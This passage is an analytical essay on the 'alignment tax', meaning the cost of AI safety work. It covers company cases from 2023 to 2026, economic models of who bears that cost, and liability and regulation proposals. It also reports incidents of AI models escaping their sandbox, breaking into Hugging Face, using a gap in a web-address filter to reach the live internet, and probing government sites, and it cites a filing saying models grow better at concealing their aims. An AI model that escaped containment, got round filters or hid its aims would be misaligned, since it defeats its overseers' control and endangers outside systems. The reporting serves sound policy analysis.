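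OpenAI's case is closer to a test of the alignment tax because it involved computing power, which product teams also wanted. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Several insiders told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*).

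The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. Rapid growth in computing power makes such a promise easier to keep each year, which makes the reported shortfall harder to excuse.

Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman returned within days. The team might have ended because of that dispute even if it had received all the chips it wanted, though the dispute does not explain the shortage. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

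### Faster tests and automatic reviews

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Criddle, 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Criddle spoke to eight people familiar with the process, some of whom blamed the cut on pressure to release models before rivals did. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. One tester said it took two months of testing to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities.

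OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That may be true, since a program can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation. But automated tests mostly check for known dangers. If a new danger takes two months of experimenting to find, a week of automated testing will miss it, regardless of the number of questions.

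Of the early cases, this one best matches Leike's time-to-deployment tax, because the tests took time, OpenAI shortened them, and insiders said competition was the reason.

The same month, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on catastrophic risks. Under the framework, the company may not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice. The 2025 revision added that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

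A reasonable argument supports this clause. If anyone can already get instructions for a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm, while their drawbacks stay the same. But every company can reason this way once one of them has released an unprotected model, and a second such model may still give criminals something the first one doesn't. The clause is a plan for responding to a careless rival, and OpenAI has not publicly announced using it, so it does not yet count as a cut.

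For years, Meta staff had checked new features for risks to privacy, children and the public before release. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still judge new and complicated issues. However, internal documents showed it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

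Most of these reviews concern apps like Instagram, not the alignment of a language model, but they are still ethical reviews. Meta's main aim was to let product teams release features sooner. How much protection was lost depends on what reviewers used to catch. If they approved 95 of 100 features unchanged and the software approves only the same 95, the company has saved time without losing any protection. But if the problems with the other five are mostly ones that a product team wouldn't think to mention in a questionnaire, the software will miss them, and most of the benefit of review is lost.

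### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which protections the company needed at each level of dangerous ability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

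Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member described the new policy as more flexible than binding the company in advance.

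Anthropic also argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted at greater length in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This resembles Decker's argument that careful companies need a lead to do any good. The argument depends on what the careful company does with its lead. If it keeps up with its rivals but spends little more than they do on safety, it has protected only its market share.

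Companies rarely cite competition as a reason for weakening a safety commitment, but Anthropic did when it withdrew its commitment to accept an open-ended delay. Such a delay could have become the largest part of its alignment tax, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic did less safety work as a result of the withdrawal. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, rules for outside reviewers and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

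Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. When it announced the change, it said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits (Anthropic, 2026). According to Shapero, it also said the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that the company had hoped for. A company may also find a promise easier to make when the danger is distant. A pause was hypothetical in 2023, but by 2026 it could have meant stopping work on the next product.

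Some outsiders saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes people who now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Voluntary policies are easy to revise. Anthropic lists three further versions of this one in April and May 2026, so a rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely much on it.

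### When companies held back

Anthropic held back a model in April 2026, even though it had dropped the promise about six weeks earlier. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview, it said the model was unusually good at hacking and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with the filters that pass some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed general sales by about two months. This is one of the few such delays in 2026 that outsiders can date.

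The danger seems to have been real, though perhaps not entirely. Epoch AI (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026) found a clear jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure that the model had become much better at finding them. If Anthropic had released Mythos without restrictions, criminals could have used this ability before defenders had time to respond.

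Anthropic may have had commercial reasons as well. A model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell gets a lot of publicity, and the selected organisations were potential customers. The company may also have been short of chips, since a large model is easier to supply to fifty organisations than to millions of people. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has admitted to investors that it underestimated how much computing power it would need. Anthropic may still have acted on principle, but because it may have had these other reasons, we can't measure how much it gave up for safety by counting two months of missing sales.

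OpenAI's restraint followed accidents. In July 2026, models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

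OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer so that it could first check the models' behaviour in smaller runs. Research that ran untrusted code had to move into stronger sandboxes, and much of the work on Astra stayed paused until it had moved. OpenAI says this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

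Part of the reason was OpenAI's own framework, which requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches the Critical level. So at least one written commitment seems to have had some effect when it became burdensome to keep. OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

Keeping staff may have been another reason for the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior people in ethics or safety who had recently left, including the heads of ethics and of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause offset some of the time it took, since a company that loses 20 experienced researchers may need more than two weeks to replace them.

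A specific incident on 20 September triggered the second pause. An agent, a model that works on a task by itself, was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that translates web addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had assumed in its safety case, a written argument for why the run was safe, that the model couldn't get to the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

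Monitoring had worked better than containment. An automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes and human reviewers saw it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI decided to start a new run with more alignment training rather than resume the affected one. Customers could use ChatGPT and the company's API throughout the pause, so OpenAI lost research time and computing power but no immediate sales.

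It is harder to say whether the authorities had any influence. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". No regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop, but a company in that position might well prefer to announce a pause before anyone proposed imposing one.

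Training resumed on 1 October under new rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for research, use by its own staff and public release. Models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

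These controls matter more for the alignment tax than the pauses do, because a two-week pause delays work only once, whereas a rule that training must happen offline applies to every later model. The controls are also harder to abandon quietly, because engineers have built them into the systems that everyone uses.

Anthropic didn't pause in August. It published a 186-page report and said that no pause was necessary if it followed the safeguards described there. Its own models had also broken into outside systems during tests, after someone connected them to the internet by mistake. 北京商报 says that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and pausing non-essential training, but gives no source. If this is correct, the transfer alone would cost about $150 million a year at $1 million per engineer, and Anthropic would also lose whatever those engineers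 would have built.

In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks while Anthropic, its closest rival, carried on. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had the harder quarter, partly because customers liked Astra. This is evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument, which holds that no company can ever stop first without losing ground. But two weeks may be too short to matter, and a delay to the largest training run would affect sales only months later.

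### What companies say about acting alone

Anthropic and OpenAI now say openly that a company that holds back alone risks falling behind. In its share prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best models. Mills quotes a warning in the prospectus that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also repeats Amodei's condition that the rest of the industry must slow down too, and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can take over the work of improving AI.

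Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits, so they list almost anything that could go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of them. Its warning that safety may fall behind doesn't mean the company plans to let that happen. But the warning counts against the idea that customers will always reward safety, because a company that believed this would have little reason to describe a conflict between safety and commercial success.

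The filing also says that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their aims, and that the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Worse tests would make it harder to judge how much to spend on safety, because a company could cut useful safety work without seeing any change in its results.

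OpenAI's public position is similar. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and that its own pause weakened its competitive position. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for an agreement among the leading developers, combined with government action to change their incentives.

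These statements are evidence of what companies want, but a company can easily say it would slow down if the others did, as long as the others don't. The companies' actions in 2026 suggest a more limited willingness to slow down. Each accepted a delay on its own when it had seen a specific danger. OpenAI set no end date for its September pause or for the hold on its largest training run, but it tied both to particular safeguards and tests, and the September pause was over by 1 October.

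### What employees report

Employees know more than outsiders about what happens to safety work, but most of them can't speak publicly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. Some want the companies to keep the models for internal use, and others want training to stop.

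Researchers and employees also told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They were predicting a decision the companies hadn't yet made. They have a good view of how such decisions are made, and many own shares in their employer, so a slowdown would cost them money too. But those who agreed to speak are probably more worried than their colleagues, and none described a specific safety project that a company had cancelled to save money.

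OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The accidents of 2026 support this point, since they happened during tests and training, before the models went on sale.

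OpenAI's firing of three safety employees around 1 October is disputed and less clear. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said she was told it was for opening an executive's email, using access she had once needed for her job and had asked the company to remove.

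OpenAI said all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once. It told staff that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns, and that it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which asked it to keep working with outside evaluators and preserve its ability to monitor models (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests first, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

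The three people dismissed were under 2% of OpenAI's safety staff by Olson's estimate, so losing them hardly changed how much safety work the company could do. The dismissals could do more damage by making others afraid to report problems, which the researchers say is already happening. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI fired the three to save money or time, so the case provides almost no evidence about the alignment tax, though it may matter a great deal for other reasons.

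### Ethics work at less famous companies

Newspapers rarely report what happens to small ethics teams at banks or companies that make hiring software. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. The most common difficulties were that nobody was accountable for the work, that companies had poor information when judging trade-offs with performance, and that incentives worked against it. Decision-makers mostly acted only in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity.

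OpenAI's pauses fit this description, since they followed a public scandal and a further escape. The finding also suggests that a company may spend little on ethics work even without a close rival, because managers who don't expect complaints have no reason to pay for it.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a study of technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development, describes three obstacles they faced. Companies organise their work around launches, so ethical concerns that could delay one are unwelcome. Managers reward measurable results, and ethics is hard to measure. Companies also reorganise so often that ethics workers keep losing the colleagues who had learned to consult them.

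The last obstacle makes it harder to tell a reorganisation from a cut. A company that moves its ethics specialists to new teams still pays the same salaries, but the specialists may achieve much less for months while they rebuild trust. Meta may have reduced its ethics work in this way without intending to. The first obstacle is the time-to-deployment tax as employees experience it. If staff learn not to raise problems in the week before a launch, a review can become less effective without anyone abolishing it.

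Many companies have little of this work to cut. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, analysed more than 6 million scientific articles and 32 million patent citations. They found that most AI firms published little or nothing on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, and that even the leading firms published far less on these subjects than on ordinary AI research. Company patents rarely cited such work. Publications are a poor measure of effort, but the study is useful because news coverage of closed ethics teams leaves out companies that never had one.

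### How often the cost was the cause

| Case | Did alignment or ethics work shrink? | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's ethics team, 2022 | Yes | Losses across the whole company |
| Meta's Responsible Innovation team, 2022 | Unclear | Reorganisation |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team, 2022–23 | In that team, though perhaps not overall | Hurry to release products, and general job cuts |
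| Meta's Responsible AI team, 2023 | Unclear | Reorganisation around generative AI |
| OpenAI's superalignment team, 2023–24 | Yes, according to insiders | Shortage of computing power, and a leadership dispute |
| OpenAI's safety tests, 2025 | Testing time did | Delay caused by the tests |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Not so far | Concern about careless competitors |
| Meta's risk reviews, 2025 | Human review did | Delay caused by the reviews |
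| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | No evidence that it did | Competition and weak regulation |

Only three of these nine cases support the claim that the alignment tax leads to cuts. OpenAI's superalignment team needed computing power that others wanted, and the tests at OpenAI and the reviews at Meta took time. These demands probably played a large part in the cuts. In two other cases, companies loosened a promise because of what rivals were doing or might do, which supports the competition argument but doesn't show that anyone did less safety work. The remaining four were mainly the result of reorganisations, general savings or a rush to release products.

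None of the nine companies' decisions seems to have been about lost capability, the part of the tax that researchers measure most. No insider has said that a company dropped an alignment method because it made a model worse at mathematics. The nearest example is Anthropic's retuning of the filters on Fable 5 after they caught harmless requests, which may have made the filters more accurate without weakening them. Companies may have fixed or avoided most losses of capability. They may also drop alignment methods to preserve capability during training, where no journalist would hear about it.

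The cases are a biased sample, because a cut is more likely to become well known if someone blames it on greed or competition. Suppose 40 companies reduce their safety work, 20 because of its cost and 20 because of an ordinary reorganisation. If journalists report half of the first group, because angry employees talk to them, but only a tenth of the second, the public hears of 12 cuts. Cost is the reason for 10 of those 12, or 83%, but for only half of all 40.

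Other biases work in the opposite direction. A company can cut safety work without dismissing anyone, by not replacing a researcher who leaves or by never scheduling a test that would have taken a month. Cost and delay probably cause these quiet cuts more often than any other kind, but almost none of them are recorded. Companies also have reason to publicise a pause, but not to mention one they considered and rejected. Nearly all the cases come from a few American companies that journalists watch closely. The record therefore shows that the cost and delay of safety work sometimes lead companies to do less of it, but not how often.

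## Who bears the cost: developers, customers or the public

A company that cuts safety work keeps the savings, while other people may bear the losses from accidents. If it does the work, it may recover part of the cost from its customers. Economists call the final division of a cost its incidence, and the party that is billed often isn't the one that bears the cost in the end. OpenAI, for instance, said customers wouldn't pay for its new safety monitoring. But if the monitoring uses chips that would otherwise have answered customers' requests, customers still bear part of the burden through slower service or tighter usage limits.

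### How much of the cost customers bear

Suppose AI companies charge 100 for a unit of service, and a safety measure adds 10 to the cost of each unit. If the price rises by p, buyers bear p and developers bear the remaining 10 − p. The size of the rise depends on two elasticities. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which developers reduce what they offer when they keep 1% less from each sale. The market settles at the price where both sides cut back equally:

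demand elasticity × p = supply elasticity × (10 − p).

Solving for p gives the share of the cost that buyers bear:

supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

Between customers and developers, the side that can cut back more easily bears less of the cost. If every developer must adopt the measure, customers can't avoid the cost by switching, so demand elasticity might be only 1. With a supply elasticity of 3, customers bear three quarters of a cost of 10, or 7.5. If only one developer adopts the measure, its customers can move to a rival, so the demand elasticity it faces might be 9. Its customers then bear a quarter of the cost, or 2.5.

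| | Buyers bear | Developers bear | Fall in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer must pay | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5% |
| One developer pays alone | 2.5 | 7.5 | 22.5% |

The company that takes a voluntary precaution therefore bears most of its cost, while customers bear most of the cost of a universal requirement. This gives companies that already pay for safety an ordinary financial reason to ask for regulation, because they gain if a law makes their rivals pay too, even if it changes nothing about their own work. So customers may have more reason than developers to object to a rule that covers everyone.

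The formula assumes many competing sellers, a small cost and an otherwise unchanged product, but a few companies dominate AI and some alignment work improves their products. A single seller with constant costs and a straight-line demand curve would raise its price by 5, whatever the elasticities. The formula also assumes that the cost grows with sales, as it does for a filter on every request. Money spent before release doesn't make the next request more expensive to answer, so developers bear it at first and can pass it on only later, for example if the expense keeps new competitors out.

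The elasticities in the example are invented, although Gan cites short-run estimates of just above 1 for demand for language-model tokens. Supply may be much less elastic than 3 when chips are scarce, because a company that already owns its chips will keep using them even if it earns less per sale. With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1, buyers would bear only 3.3 of the 10.

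### How each group pays

Developers bear the cost through lower profits and lost market share. The loss falls on their shareholders, including employees who own shares, and may also weaken their future models, since a company that earns less has less to spend on research.

Customers can pay more even if the advertised price stays the same. If a $20 subscription used to allow 100 long requests a month and now allows 90, each request costs 11% more. Customers are also worse off when a model refuses a legitimate request, when a company routes the request to a weaker model, or when a better model arrives late. A business may pass its costs on, so a hospital's patients can bear part of the alignment tax without using the model.

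The public suffers the harm from accidents, funds government research and testing, and waits longer for AI's benefits. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company's prospectus covers AI's potential harm to shareholders but not to anyone else. Chakravorti and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the costs. The harms he finds missing from the prospectus include a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagging a person in the Netherlands and a Polish doctor's skills declining through reliance on an algorithm.

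These two people were harmed by AI systems that worked badly, or that people relied on too much. Chakravorti's third example is a Kenyan content moderator who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic material. Developers need such labels to teach models what to avoid, so this worker bore part of the burden of alignment itself, which no company's accounts would show.

### What happens when nobody pays for safety

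*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) illustrates externalities with a self-driving car, whose failures can injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as its passengers. Passengers can refuse to buy a dangerous car, but pedestrians have no say in the purchase, so the manufacturer has too little reason to protect them. Companies also provide too little safety when some of its benefits go to outsiders.

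Suppose a safeguard costs 10 per unit and prevents an expected harm of 24, of which 4 would fall on customers and 20 on strangers. Customers would pay at most 4 for it, so no company could sell it at a profit. Leaving it out saves developers and customers 10 but costs society 24. If the law made developers pay for the harm to strangers, they would spend less by adding the safeguard. The total cost would then fall from 24 to 10, and it would shift from mostly strangers to developers and customers.

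The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), applies this argument to AI, especially to harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A diffuse harm might be a fraud that takes $5 from each of a million people, none of whom would sue over so little. A delayed harm might be the loss of a professional skill that people notice only years later. A harm might be hard to trace because a criminal used several companies' models and nobody can show which one mattered. In each case, the victims may be unable to make the company pay, even if the law is on their side.

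The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* compares such harms to pollution and tobacco. It also mentions early airlines, some of which cut corners on safety because aircraft were expensive and profits were thin. Flying is now very safe, and passengers pay for much of that safety in their fares. But air crashes are visible and investigators can usually find the cause, which makes it much easier to write good rules for airlines than for AI.

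Companies can spend too little on safety for reasons other than externalities. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies, the company that supplies the chatbot underinvests even though its customers would pay for more safety.

### Should customers or capability research give up the computing power?

If developers are required to do more safety research, they will need extra computing power for it. Gan compares taking that computing power from customers with taking it from capability research.

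The baseline uses the same 18-month scenario as Gan's model of racing companies, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator wants to lower that chance but cannot take away more than 11.5% of the value customers would have received from the service in those 18 months (about two months' worth) or delay any new capability by more than 12 months.

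Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. If customers' share of computing power falls from 45% to 35.2%, they lose 22% of their computing power but only 11.5% of the value, because √(35.2/45) is about 0.885. The share for safety research nearly triples, to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

The regulator can lower the chance of catastrophe to 51%, with the same total loss to customers, by requiring most of the safety research early. The best schedule that Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety research and returns to 5% about halfway to the final level of capability. Early findings protect against every later danger, and customers lose less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. If development at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe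 instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the final model by about three days. The delay gives safety researchers more time, so such a point reduces the total danger by 25% more than one taken from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the company will free up when it finishes capability research.

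The answer therefore depends on how many of those chips customers can use:

| Customers' share after the research ends | Danger removed per unit of lost service when research pays, compared with when customers pay |
|---|---|
| 95% (customers can use all the freed chips) | About a quarter less |
| 63.5% | The same |
| 45% (customers can use none of them) | About a third more |

Gan calls the 63.5% the funding threshold. Above it, the computing power should come from customers, because taking it from capability research would delay a large improvement for them. Below it, some should also come from capability research.

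All of these numbers follow from assumptions, and Gan says they aren't estimates. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplies the 75%, puts the risk at 40% under a system of safety cases. Gan chose to treat that 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and used it to set how well safety research works in the model. That choice makes safety research productive. If the research achieved less, the fall from 75% to 51% would be smaller.

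The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once the company has built its most advanced AI. When Gan drops that assumption, a fixed rule that costs customers the same 11.5% leaves the chance of catastrophe at over 99%. So the fall to 51% applies to a world with a single dangerous period, and we can infer little from it about a world where the danger continues.

Whether customers or capability research should give up chips depends just as much on how the value of the service rises with computing power. If it rises with the fourth root instead of the square root, research should give them up, regardless of how many chips customers can use later. If it rises with the power 0.75, customers should give them up in every case. Nobody has measured which exponent is right. The starting probability of catastrophe doesn't affect the threshold between the two choices.

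The company's starting allocation matters too. If capability research already takes more than 64% of the computing power, cutting it by one percentage point causes so little delay that computing power for safety work should always come from research. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take computing power for extra safety work from capability research, since customers already want more service than the company can supply. However, the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use. If those took ten percentage points, research could be as low as 63%, and the best choice would again depend on how many freed chips customers could use.

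The model contains no prices, so it doesn't show who loses money. A company that moved chips from serving customers to safety research might raise its prices and lose little revenue, or keep them the same and lose a lot.

### Ways of moving the bill

Governments and companies can change who pays in several ways, each with its own weakness.

| Method | Who pays first | Who probably bears the cost | Main weakness |
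|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers, after an accident | Developers and customers | Damage can exceed what a company is able to pay |
| Mandatory testing | Developers, or taxpayers if officials run the tests | Mostly customers | Tests can miss new dangers |
| Fines | Companies that break the rules | Their shareholders | A fine can be smaller than the saving |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Nobody has to use the results |
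| Agreements among companies | The companies | Mostly customers | Antitrust law and broken promises |

Several American proposals would make developers pay for more of the harm their models do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives that would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another House draft, from October 2026, that would make it easier for injured people to sue. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) covers a draft from March that would also put a duty of care on deployers, the companies that use AI in their own products.

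The RISE Act would leave more of the cost with customers. Developers would have to publish their models' specifications, but doctors, lawyers and financial advisers would remain legally responsible for checking what the models produce (PYMNTS). This makes sense for mistakes that a professional can easily catch, such as a wrong dose in a prescription, but less so for a flaw that appears once in a million requests, which the developer might find by testing but a single doctor never would.

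Stricter liability still can't make a bankrupt company pay. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' opinions, quotes one anonymous expert on the extreme case, in which AI causes human extinction and nobody is left to hold the developer liable. The expert argues that developers therefore face "privatized profits but socialized harms".

Compulsory insurance might help with disasters short of that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers would insist on minimum precautions before covering a company against catastrophe. Suppose the law required $50 billion of cover, and the chance of a claim for the full amount was 1% a year. The premium would have to be at least $500 million, and a safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer about $250 million a year. The company would then pay for the risk every year,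 even if the disaster never happened. This matters most for young companies, which may have to grow quickly or lose their investors, and so have little reason to think about rare events. But insurers would be guessing at the probability, and none could cover damage of several trillion dollars.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three main bills on advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Taxpayers would presumably pay those evaluators unless the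 government charged developers a fee.

A compulsory wait for approval would cost a developer less than a voluntary delay of the same length, because its rivals would have to wait too. Customers would bear more of the cost, since none of the leading companies could sell them the new model sooner. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. In Gan's terms, safety would then come at the expense of capability research. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, which is the length of the entire race in Gan's scenario, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately.

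The three December bills also differ from an earlier Senate draft in that none of them would override stronger state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the September draft combined a duty of care with a provision to override state laws. A single national rule saves developers the expense of following fifty different ones, but if it is weaker than the state laws it replaces, some of that saving comes from giving people less protection.

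Some testing doesn't depend on Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given advanced AI developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for firmer rules, with binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Their case has some support, since Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

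The European Union already has stronger powers than any of these bills would need to create. According to The Next Web, since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion, so a company of that size would save money by leaving out a $3 billion safeguard if it had to pay the fine only once.

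Restricting sales is a stronger threat. If a fifth of the same company's revenue came from the EU, losing that market would cost it over $13 billion a year in sales. But European customers would also lose a product they wanted. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to say how the new laws in Europe, South Korea and California would affect risk.

Taxpayers can also pay for alignment research directly. The Alignment Project's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes a UK-led fund of over £15 million, with money from governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropy. That is very little compared with what AI companies spend. Fox (2025) estimated in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. The estimate is probably out of date, since Anthropic alone may have used about $300 million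 of computing power for safety research in one quarter of 2026.

Fox proposed a Global Alignment Fund. He calculated that if eleven countries with AI safety institutes each contributed 1% of their public research budgets, total spending on alignment would rise almost tenfold. The countries' combined output is about $60 trillion. If they spend 3% of that on research and governments provide a fifth of the money, public research budgets total about $360 billion, and 1% of that is $3.6 billion. If the research produced cheaper methods that anyone could use, it would lower the alignment tax for every developer. A company has less reason to fund such work because its rivals would benefit too. But a company that ignores alignment could also ignore the published methods.

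An agreement among companies to slow down spreads the cost among competitors without a law. It also stops customers from avoiding the cost by switching providers. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, on behalf of paying users across the United States. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal when they publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

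The subscribers' economic argument is plausible. If one company slows down, its customers can leave, and in the earlier example they bear 2.5 of the 10. If all the leading companies slow down together, customers bear 7.5. But the argument leaves out what subscribers would gain from a lower risk of disaster. Four people can also publicly agree on a goal without making a deal, and the companies' training pauses in 2026 followed accidents and the companies' own rules rather than a joint plan.

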